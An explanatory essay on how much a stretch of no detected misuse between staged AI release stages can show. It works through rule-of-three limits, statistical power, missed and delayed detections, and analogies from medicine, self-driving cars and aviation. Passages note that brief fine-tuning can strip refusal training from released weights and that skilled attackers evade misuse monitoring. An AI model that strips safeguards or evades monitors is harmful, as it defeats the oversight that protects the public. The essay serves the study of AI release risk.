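# What no detected misuse between AI model release stages can and cannot show

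## Why do developers treat a period without misuse as evidence?

Staged release means giving people access to an AI model in steps. A developer might first let a few outside partners use a new model, then sell access to the public, and only later, if at all, let anyone download the model itself. Between steps, the developer watches how people use it. When months pass and the developer detects no serious misuse, developers sometimes treat that as a reason to take the next step. Whether it is a good reason depends mostly on how much misuse the developer should have expected to see by then if the model were dangerous.

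### Open weights

At the last step, people download the model's weights, also called parameters. These are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters. Many people loosely call such models "open source", but most of these releases leave out the training code and the data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains with Meta's Llama models as its example.

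A developer can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot call back copies on other people's machines. While a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix a flaw for every user at once, close an abuser's account or switch the model off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write technical standards, lists losing the ability to switch a model off as a source of risk in its own right.

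Developers also lose safeguards when they release a model's weights. Filters that screen requests and answers run on the server, so they aren't included in the release. Training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests stays in the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training can often remove it. Most would-be abusers don't need the skill to do this, since one competent team can post the altered model for everyone else.

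Developers also see less of how people use a model once its weights are public. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued in July 2026 that open models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, partly because released weights "cannot be withdrawn" and partly because it is hard to monitor what people do with them. Some indirect signals remain, such as abuse of similar models that a company still hosts. But a developer has to learn most of what it can from monitoring its own users before it publishes the weights.

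### The usual ladder

Thinking Machines Lab is a start-up that the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded. Ghaffary (2026) reported the launch of its first model, Inkling, with open weights, in July 2026. Two weeks later the company described how a more cautious release could go, in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Its stages are roughly the ones that other developers use:

| Stage | What users can do | What the developer keeps |
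|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations, often security teams, send requests to the model | A view of all use, and the power to change or withdraw the model |
| Monitored public access | Anyone can send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software) | The same, with far more users to watch |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users train the model further on their own data, while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Monitoring, some guardrails, the power to revoke access |
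| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model | Almost nothing |

Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar of these stages. It lets users change the model's behaviour, so it allows worse misuse than plain requests do, but the developer can still see what happens and stop it. Thinking Machines has an interest in this stage because it runs such a service, Tinker, but the reasoning still holds.

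Not every developer uses these stages. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. Z.ai went through its stages much faster with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold the weights back for two weeks and give selected security partners access in the meantime. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the weights were on the download platform Hugging Face on 28 August.

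A developer also doesn't always decide when a stage ends. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

Releasing open weights, the last stage, differs so much from the earlier stages that some developers assess it separately. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate risk assessments for its hosted service and its open weights. Any model the company plans to open must be tested without the hosted service's guardrails. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported the policy in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) and noted that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day later, so it is unclear whether the policy stands.

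### What the time between stages is for

A release stage can serve several purposes at once. The developer can learn from real users, who try things that no test team thought of. The developer can also use the time to repair safeguards. Gipiškis and colleagues allow for more safety training between the closed stage and the release of weights, and point out that a flaw does less damage while few people have access. A stage can also give defenders time to prepare. For example, a company that maintains a web browser could use the new model to find and patch holes in its own code before attackers have the same tool.

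Commey (2026) states in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that such a head start requires the chosen defenders to finish putting their protection in place before the weights become public and before capable adversaries get a comparable model another way, such as through theft or a competitor's release. This condition doesn't depend on whether anyone misuses the model in the meantime, so a stage may succeed as a head start despite a dozen serious incidents. It fails if software vendors leave their vulnerabilities unpatched, even if no one misuses the model.

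A quiet interval is a stage during which the developer detected no misuse of the kind in question. How much such an interval proves is therefore a question only about the information it provides. Z.ai told the public that it needed its two weeks to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's controls. A developer with that reason for staging need not claim that two quiet weeks showed anything, and someone who thinks quiet intervals prove very little can still favour staging.

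### The inference, and the question it leaves open

The trouble starts when a developer reasons like this: "We detected nothing bad, so the next stage is safe enough."

The entry on staged release in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues comes close to recommending that developers treat a period without misuse as evidence. The developer first offers the model through an interface, to trusted partners or to the public, to learn what it can do and to detect harmful features. After a period, the developer can publish the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The entry does not specify how long the period should be or what should happen during it to produce that confidence. This is reasonable for a catalogue that describes measures without prescribing when to use them, but a developer who follows the entry still has to decide what justifies confidence, and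 the absence of incidents is the easiest justification to use.

In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interviewee from technical development suggested opening a system gradually in the same order, with research papers first, then an interface, then the weights. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage either, and estimated that serious research on social harms needs weeks, months or sometimes years.

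Thinking Machines' rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. The company stresses that the sequence need not end with open weights, and it acknowledges that it has no full standard for applying the rule. The company has yet to settle what a developer needs to know before it takes the next step, how much allowance to make for uncertainty, and which findings should make a developer pause. It promised a more detailed framework, with stop conditions, as it learns from Inkling and later models.

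Thinking Machines did not need evidence from a period without misuse to justify releasing Inkling. It ran its own tests, had four outside organisations probe the model, and trained versions that comply with harmful requests to see what an abuser could get out of the weights. The results were in line with open models that people could already download, so the company concluded that one more was unlikely to add material risk. That argument stops working as a developer nears the frontier, because a model that is clearly ahead of everything available for download has no comparable open model. The company expects to have to change its approach at that point, and it would then have to rely much more on evidence from the earlier release stages.

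It can be reasonable to infer that a model is safe from a period without detected misuse. If a dangerous model would almost certainly have caused visible trouble by now, the lack of visible trouble is strong evidence that the model is not dangerous. Similarly, an engineer who sends a software update to a million users and hears no complaints for a week has good reason to think the update works. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model is to have caused visible trouble by then, and that likelihood differs enormously from one kind of misuse to another.

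### Frequent misuse and severe misuse

Some misuse is common and limited in its effects, meaning that there are many events and each harms only a few people, though the harm to each victim may be severe. Spam is the clearest example. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes apps built on image generators that people have used to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, with minors among both the users and the victims. It also mentions malicious code that people produced with early versions of ChatGPT and Bard. If a new model attracts this kind of misuse, a developer that monitors its service should find out within weeks.

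Severe misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause very large harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. The cases that worry Anthropic are cyberattacks and biological attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that developers, in their model reports, and risk teams at government AI institutes treat a major attack of this kind as a credible concern. It forecasts how a first event might happen, with no past events to study.

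Some cases are harder to classify. Solaiman and colleagues also cite cases in which people consulted popular AI interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks. Whether such a case counts as severe misuse depends on the scale of the harm and how much the model contributed. A developer that wants to learn something from a stage should decide what counts as severe before the stage begins. Otherwise, it can define severe misuse afterwards in a way that excludes whatever happened.

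The decision to publish weights depends largely on the risk of severe misuse, because neither the harm nor the release can be undone. But severe misuse is also the kind that a few months of monitoring is least likely to reveal. A developer may have excellent data on spam and still know almost nothing about the risk that matters most for its decision.

### Three quantities and a running example

We need three quantities to put numbers on this. The misuse rate λ (lambda) is the expected number of misuse events of a given kind per year during the stage. The observation time T is the length of the stage in years. The detection probability d is the chance that someone notices a misuse event and traces it to the model before the developer decides on the next step. An attack that people notice but don't trace to the model by then counts as undetected.

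A developer can calculate how many detections to expect by multiplying the yearly number of misuse cases, the share it catches, and the length of the period in years. If spammers abuse a model 1,000 times a year and the developer catches only 1% of cases, it should expect 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 detections over half a year. Detecting none would then be surprising, even though the monitoring is poor.

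In an example involving severe misuse, a developer offers a model through an interface for six months (T = 0.5) and then has to decide whether to publish the weights, without knowing whether the model is dangerous or safe. At this stage, a dangerous model leads to one severe misuse event every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and the developer detects half of such events in time (d = 0.5). A safe model leads to none. Over the six months, a dangerous model therefore leads to an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 severe events and 0.125 detected ones, or one detection per eight such stages.

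These numbers are illustrative. A first major attack is still only a forecast, so there are no past events from which to estimate λ, and d is about as hard to estimate. The example also treats models as either dangerous or safe, which is too simple for real models. Its λ describes misuse through a monitored interface, which may be a poor guide to what people do once they have the weights. Because the example leaves out false alarms, a single detected event would show that the model is dangerous. Six months without a detection is harder to interpret.

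## How low a misuse rate can a quiet interval rule out?

A developer can start to interpret a quiet interval by asking which misuse rates would make it surprising. Six months without severe misuse would be almost impossible if it happened once a week on average, so the developer can rule out that rate, but six quiet months would be normal if it happened once in ten years. The calculations below use a standard statistical method to find which rates can be ruled out. They assume that the developer notices every event, so they show the most that a quiet interval could rule out.

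### The rule of three

The algebra is easiest for a series of separate trials, such as operations on patients. Let p be the probability of a bad event in one trial. Each trial then passes without one with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller the chance of a clean record. The dividing line is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

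(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the limit is p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/300, or 1%. This approximation is close to the exact result. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula and finds that it takes 29 clean trials to bring the limit below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1% and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

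A release stage has no obvious trials, because someone could misuse the model at any moment. But we can cut the stage into N short slices of equal length and treat each slice as a trial. If the misuse rate is λ events per year and the stage lasts T years, each slice contains an event with probability of about λT/N. The chance that all N slices are quiet is (1 − λT/N)^N, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λT). Setting it to 5% gives the version of the rule for time:

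e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/T

| Length of the quiet interval | T in years | 95% upper limit on events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0.033 | 91 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 12 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 6 |
| 9 months | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1 | 3 |

Stable Diffusion was open only to researchers for twelve days before its weights became public, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Even if no misuse had been detected in either period, the first would not have ruled out a rate of one misuse event every four days, or the second a rate of one every three months.

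To halve the limit, a developer has to wait twice as long, and getting it down to one event per decade would take 30 quiet years. Six quiet months rule out only rates above six a year. In the running example, a dangerous model has a rate of 0.5 a year, which is twelve times lower, so the developer cannot rule out that its model is dangerous.

### What "95% confidence" means

Suppose that twenty developers each run a six-month stage, and that each of their models leads to six severe events a year. On average, one of the twenty will see a quiet interval by luck. The 5% is this one-in-twenty chance that a model exactly at the limit produces a quiet interval.

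This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below six. The calculation assumes a rate and works out how likely a quiet interval would be. Working out the probability of a rate from a quiet interval also requires a judgement about how plausible each rate was beforehand, which Bayesian treatments of zero events include. Kalra and Paddock (2016) make the same distinction in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars. They explain that once the data are in, the confidence interval either contains the true rate or does not, so they refer to a confidence level and avoid the word "probability".

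As *R-BED* points out, the upper limit isn't a measurement of the rate either. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that starts putting low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nothing has gone wrong. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, but they propose a best estimate of 2/(5n), where n is the number of patients, which is only 0.4% here.

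A developer can't present six quiet months as proof of a low misuse rate, nor can a critic present the upper limit of six attacks a year as a forecast.

A developer can also choose a confidence level other than 95%. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the limit after six quiet months rises to about nine events a year. For 50% confidence, the 3 becomes 0.7, and the limit drops to 1.4. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. But a developer can't recall published weights the way a manufacturer can recall a faulty component, so it has reason to ask for more than 95% before publishing them.

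### Independent events and a constant rate

The rule of three assumes that events occur independently, but misuse often comes in bursts because once someone posts a way around a model's safeguards, others copy it. If events come in bursts of ten, six quiet months limit the rate to six bursts a year, which allows 60 events. A clean record is weaker evidence when events cluster, because long gaps between clusters are normal.

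Dependence also matters for tasks with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of what failed attempts by AI agents prove about later attempts, gives an example in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds in one campaign out of 100, the chance of completing two steps is also one in 100, but treating the steps as independent would put it at one in 10,000. Having a working way around the safeguards could be such a condition, since an attacker with one may get help with every step of a plan and an attacker without one may get no help at all.

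The rate also has to stay constant, and it may not, because a serious attack takes preparation. If attackers need four months to learn what a new model can do and make plans, an attack could occur only in the last two months of a six-month stage. The developer then has only two months of useful observation, and the limit is 18 events a year instead of six.

Developers make this harder by improving their safeguards during a stage. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem with software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they think only a long run without failure can give confidence that it hasn't. Applied strictly, this means the quiet interval starts over with every change to the model or its filters. That seems too harsh for a small change that can only block more requests, but it is right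 for a new version of the model.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a discussion among safety engineers in which Strigini defended the RAND calculation and again noted that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". That means the same roads and driving patterns for cars, and for a language model, the same users with the same goals and the same tricks.

Finally, every missed event makes the true limit higher than the one in the table.

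### Per year, per user or per attempt

A limit on events per year applies only to the number of people who had access during the stage, because the same model can produce more misuse with more users. Suppose a million people use a model during a stage and none of them misuses it severely. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million on the probability that a user severely misuses the model. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million similar people for the same length of time, up to 300 severe events would be consistent with that limit.

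*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes this problem for individual requests. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in public use handle billions a day. The researchers also found that many requests have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer, so a request that the model almost always refuses will sometimes succeed if someone sends it often enough. Under the rule of three, a trial with a million requests and no harmful answers is still consistent with up to 3,000 harmful answers a day once the model handles a billion requests a day.

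It is also not obvious what counts as an attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps that an AI agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 real-world attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps all its progress after a failure, we can say the same for only ten attempts.

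Someone misusing a chatbot can often build on earlier attempts. They keep a partial answer even if the next request fails, and can take it to a new account or a different model. A developer who treats each blocked conversation as a failed attempt from scratch will conclude too much from the record.

Any claim of zero events therefore needs a denominator, meaning the number of users, requests or months it covers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report zero or near-zero results in safety tests, and notes that a result of 0% without a denominator can't be used to calculate how high the true rate might be. Unless the developer also explains how it rounds, readers can't be sure that 0% means zero events. "No severe misuse during the preview" also lacks a denominator unless the developer says how many people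 took part and for how long.

### How likely a stage is to reveal a dangerous model

A developer who is still planning a stage can use the same calculation to find the stage's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting at least one misuse event if the model is dangerous. If the developer detects every event, the power is 1 − e^(−λT), or one minus the probability of a quiet interval.

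In the running example, λ is 0.5 per year and T is 0.5 years, so λT is 0.25 and the power is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. Even with perfect monitoring, a developer who cleared models after six months without detected misuse would clear about 78% of those with this misuse rate.

A stage's chance of revealing a harm depends on how often the harm occurs as well as how long the stage lasts. A 12-day stage has a 96% chance of revealing a harm that occurs 100 times a year, while a six-month stage has only a 0.5% chance of revealing one that occurs once a century. The longer stage is the weaker test because the harm is 10,000 times rarer and the stage is only about 15 times longer.

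A developer can also fix the power first and solve for the time T. For 80% power, e^(−λT) must be 0.2, so T is about 1.6/λ. For 95% power, T is about 3/λ, which is the rule of three again.

| Misuse rate if the model is dangerous | Time for 80% power | Time for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 6 days | 11 days |
| 1 a month | 7 weeks | 3 months |
| 1 a year | 1.6 years | 3 years |
| 1 every two years (the running example) | 3.2 years | 6 years |
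| 1 a century | 160 years | 300 years |

A stage of several weeks or months is long enough to reveal everyday abuse, but even the nine-month GPT-2 release was shorter than the third row requires. No commercial developer would wait long enough to rule out a harm that a dangerous model would cause once every few years, and the model would be obsolete by the end of the wait.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds the same divide in safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful requests that testers send to a model. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such requests, testing it on 299 keeps the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5%. AdvBench, a well-known benchmark, has 520. For rare and catastrophic harms, existing benchmarks are about a thousand times too small.

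Kaur directs this argument partly against people who dismiss clean test results altogether. If a tester sends 520 requests to learn whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers. Seeing none would be surprising at that rate, and by Kaur's measure it is 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as seeing exactly one. If the rate being tested were one in 100,000, the same clean record would provide almost no evidence.

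### Rare events can cause most of the expected harm

Severe misuse can matter even if it is too rare to show up in six months. The expected harm from each kind of misuse is its rate multiplied by the harm that one event does, so a low rate can still mean large expected harm if each event is severe enough.

Suppose a common kind of misuse occurs 100 times a year and costs its victims $10,000 each time, while a rare attack occurs once a century and does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year from the common misuse and $100 million a year from the attack. Six quiet months can't rule out the attack, because its rate of 0.01 a year is 600 times lower than the limit for that interval, yet it accounts for 99% of the combined expected harm.

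These amounts are invented, but the gap between them is so wide that other plausible figures would lead to the same conclusion. The attack would have to occur at a rate of once in 10,000 years for its expected harm to be as low as that of the common misuse. To show by waiting that the rate is that low, a developer would need 30,000 quiet years.

Multiplying the damage by the upper limit would be a mistake in the other direction. Six attacks a year at $10 billion each come to $60 billion a year, but that figure mostly reflects how short the stage was. A shorter stage would make the same model look even worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be cautious can lead to bad results in later decisions. Quigley and colleagues add that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

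Expected harm may also be the wrong measure for some decisions. *R-BED* holds that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any release, since hardly any powerful technology has zero chance of contributing to a disaster. A weaker view is that developers should be more careful with irreversible harms than with others. On that view, a rare attack matters even more than its share of the expected harm suggests, and the quiet interval is even less help.

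### Surgery and drug trials

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. Quigley and colleagues credit the rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in a medical journal, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. The paper recommended calculating 3/n for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't exclude a death rate of 3%, which would be terrible for a routine procedure.

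In another example from Quigley and colleagues, a national audit finds that 1% of sepsis cases end in a preventable death. One hospital changes its procedures and then sees no such deaths among 50 patients. The upper limit on the risk is 3/50, or 6%. The clean record is compatible with a risk six times the national figure, so it can't show that the new procedures are any better than the old ones.

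The usual formula for a margin of error fails when there are no events. It uses the square root of the number of events, so the margin is also zero and the result looks perfectly precise. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in emergency medicine, notes that the common approximations don't work in this case and that studies often leave out the confidence interval.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient out of 10,000, and a company tests it on 3,000 people. The trial has a 26% chance of including at least one such reaction. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would need to test 30,000 people. If it sells the drug to 10 million patients after a clean trial, about 1,000 of them will have the reaction.

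Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for trials with enough statistical power. Medical researchers concluded that trials were still useful, but that a trial supports a claim only as strong as its power allows.

No affordable trial can rule out every rare side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, and they can take it off the market. The approval doesn't have to rest on the trial alone. Similarly, a company that offers a model through an interface can keep monitoring for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, until it publishes the weights.

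### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same calculation as above, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

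That is the least demanding version, since it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. A stricter target also lengthens the test. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the target at half the failure rate of human drivers, adds a safety factor of two, and arrives at 844 million miles without a failure.

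More common accidents can be measured over fewer miles. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough for a meaningful result. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, enough to establish that they had fewer crashes with injuries, and fewer in which an airbag opened, than human drivers. But typical human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have about a 30% chance of having none.

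By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across all its cities, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The RAND test also requires that no one die over that distance. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on the same routes. It also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

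Waymo collected these miles mainly by carrying passengers, so it was already offering the service whose safety was in question. Kalra and Paddock had predicted that no developer could drive so far before offering the cars for public use. Waymo could expand city by city because it can stop its cars at any time. A developer with a hosted model can also expand access gradually because it can stop the service, and more users will produce evidence faster. But the extra evidence comes from exposing more people to the risk, and the developer has to collect it before the weights are public.

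### Life-critical software

The most extreme requirements come from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years. By the rule of three, a convincing demonstration without failures would take about three times as long.

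Littlewood and Strigini show why the target for a critical aircraft system is as low as one failure in a billion hours. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years and one critical system meets the target, there is still about a 10% chance that the system will fail catastrophically on at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems. As with the hundred million users, a tiny risk per unit adds up over many units.

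Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a period without failures shows an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion. The result depends on how they represent having no opinion, but they point out that other reasonable choices, and classical confidence limits, usually agree to within a factor of ten, so changing the method would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

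Faster testing narrows the gap in some cases. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation reproduces real conditions and detects failures when they occur. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is one fixed limit.

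But their basic conclusion stood. When a requirement is too strict for anyone to verify before a system goes into use, its owners can keep the system out of service, use it and admit that their confidence is limited, or start with a less strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini preferred openly choosing a less strict requirement to certifying a system on insufficient evidence, because the decision then becomes about how much risk society is willing to accept.

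## Does "not detected" mean "did not happen"?

A developer that detects no severe misuse for six months may have missed some. The limits calculated so far assume perfect detection, so they are too low by an amount that depends on the detection probability d.

### What missed events do to the limit

Since the developer makes only dλ detections a year on average, the rule of three limits dλ instead of λ:

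dλT ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/(dT)

In the running example, d and T are both 0.5, so the upper limit rises from 6 severe events a year with perfect detection to 12. The stage's statistical power falls from 22% to 1 − e^(−0.125), or about 12%. If the developer caught only one event in ten, the limit would be 60 a year and the power about 2.5%.

A developer that has detected no misuse can't tell from that alone whether severe events are rare or mostly go undetected. Suppose one model leads to an average of one severe event every two years, and its developer detects every one. Another leads to an average of 50 a year, and its developer detects 1% of them. In both cases the rate of detected events, dλ, is 0.5 a year, and the developer has a 78% chance of detecting nothing in six months. Waiting longer doesn't distinguish the cases, because a longer period without detections lowers the upper limit on dλ but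 doesn't separate d from λ. To separate them, the developer needs other evidence about d, for example from planting test cases and counting how many its monitors catch.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Every cyber operation in it used the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and pointed to the safeguards on them. Those safeguards may well be the reason. The same monitoring team caught many attackers on other models, so its detection works at least some of the time. But any attackers who got past the stronger safeguards could also be the ones best at staying hidden, in which case Anthropic would also have found nothing.

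The probability of detecting common misuse is a poor guide to the probability of detecting severe misuse. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated actors, while more capable ones make their work look legitimate. A developer might catch 90% of scammers but only 10% of state-backed hackers. If it used 90% for both, it would calculate an upper limit of about 7 attacks a year by the hackers instead of 60.

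The formula also assumes that the developer has an independent chance of catching each event, but monitoring can miss a whole category of misuse. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer's monitors catch every event of some kind and an even chance that they catch none. On average d is still 0.5, but the probability of an interval with no detections never falls below 50%, however often the misuse occurs. A period without detections therefore can't give a 95% limit, however long it lasts.

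### Events that come to light too late

Some events come to light only after the developer has decided, and the d of 0.5 in the running example already excludes them. To see how much they matter, suppose instead that half of all severe events eventually come to light, after an average delay of four months. Suppose also that the delay is exponentially distributed, so that each of these events, while still hidden, has the same chance of coming to light in any given month, however old it is.

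Of the events that come to light eventually, the share that do so within s months is then 1 − e^(−s/4). An event on the first day of a six-month stage has six months to surface, so the share is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. For an event one month before the decision it is 22%, and for one on the last day it is close to zero. Adding up these shares over the whole stage gives the effective observation time, which is the length of a stage without delays that would produce as many detections:

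∫₀⁶ (1 − e^(−s/4)) ds = 6 − 4 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) ≈ 6 − 3.1 = 2.9 months

So six months of waiting gives the developer 2.9 months' worth of evidence, or 0.24 years. Multiplying that by λ = 0.5 and by the 0.5 chance that an event is ever detected gives 0.06 expected detections. The power is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%.

| Length of the stage | Effective observation time | Power | 95% upper limit on severe events per year |
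|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19 hours | 0.05% | 2,800 |
| 3 months | 0.9 months | 2% | 81 |
| 6 months | 2.9 months | 6% | 25 |
| 1 year | 8.2 months | 16% | 9 |
| 2 years | 20 months | 34% | 3.6 |

Delays in detecting misuse matter most for short stages. A long stage loses about four months of useful observation time, which is the average delay, while a two-week stage like Z.ai's loses nearly all of it. How the delays are distributed around that average matters less. If every event took exactly four months to surface, six months of waiting would provide two months of useful observation, and the power would be 4%.

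### Four links between an attack and its detection

To trace an attack back to a model, somebody has to notice the attack, recognise that AI played a part, work out which model it was, and tell the developer. The detection probability, d, is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. Even if each step succeeded 84% of the time, d would be only about 0.5.

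The AI's part in misuse can be hard to recognise because it often leaves no mark on the result. In October 2026 OpenAI closed accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that had set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Someone checking that material for signs of machine-written text would have found little. The operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that these updates gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

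Working out which model an attacker used can be just as hard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models. Sometimes even the user is wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed requests for its Kimi models to Claude and shown customers Claude's answers without telling them. It also found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied a different model. Police who found one of these customers' chat histories after an attack could easily blame the wrong developer.

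A developer that monitors its interface can find misuse in its own records before there is any harm to trace. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as ways to find suspicious activity. If the developer keeps logs, it can also search them again once it knows what to look for.

The logs have gaps, though. Developers agree not to keep any data from some business customers. Anthropic found one platform that used a no-retention service of this kind, and routed its traffic through the United States, to give dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. In another case, a French-speaking activist hacked political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that customers use to send requests. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the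 keys' owners.

Once people download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer receives no requests from them and has no logs to search. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer also can't trace specific instances of misuse to a source. Developers can try to embed watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that identify altered copies, but Tse and colleagues find these harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models served through an interface. They describe the methods for monitoring a model after an open release as underdeveloped.

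OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described a much larger programme of harassment that ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open models, on its own machines. Those models' developers would have had no logs of this. OpenAI found out because a participant also used a monitored service and asked it for help with the reports.

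### How long discovery has taken

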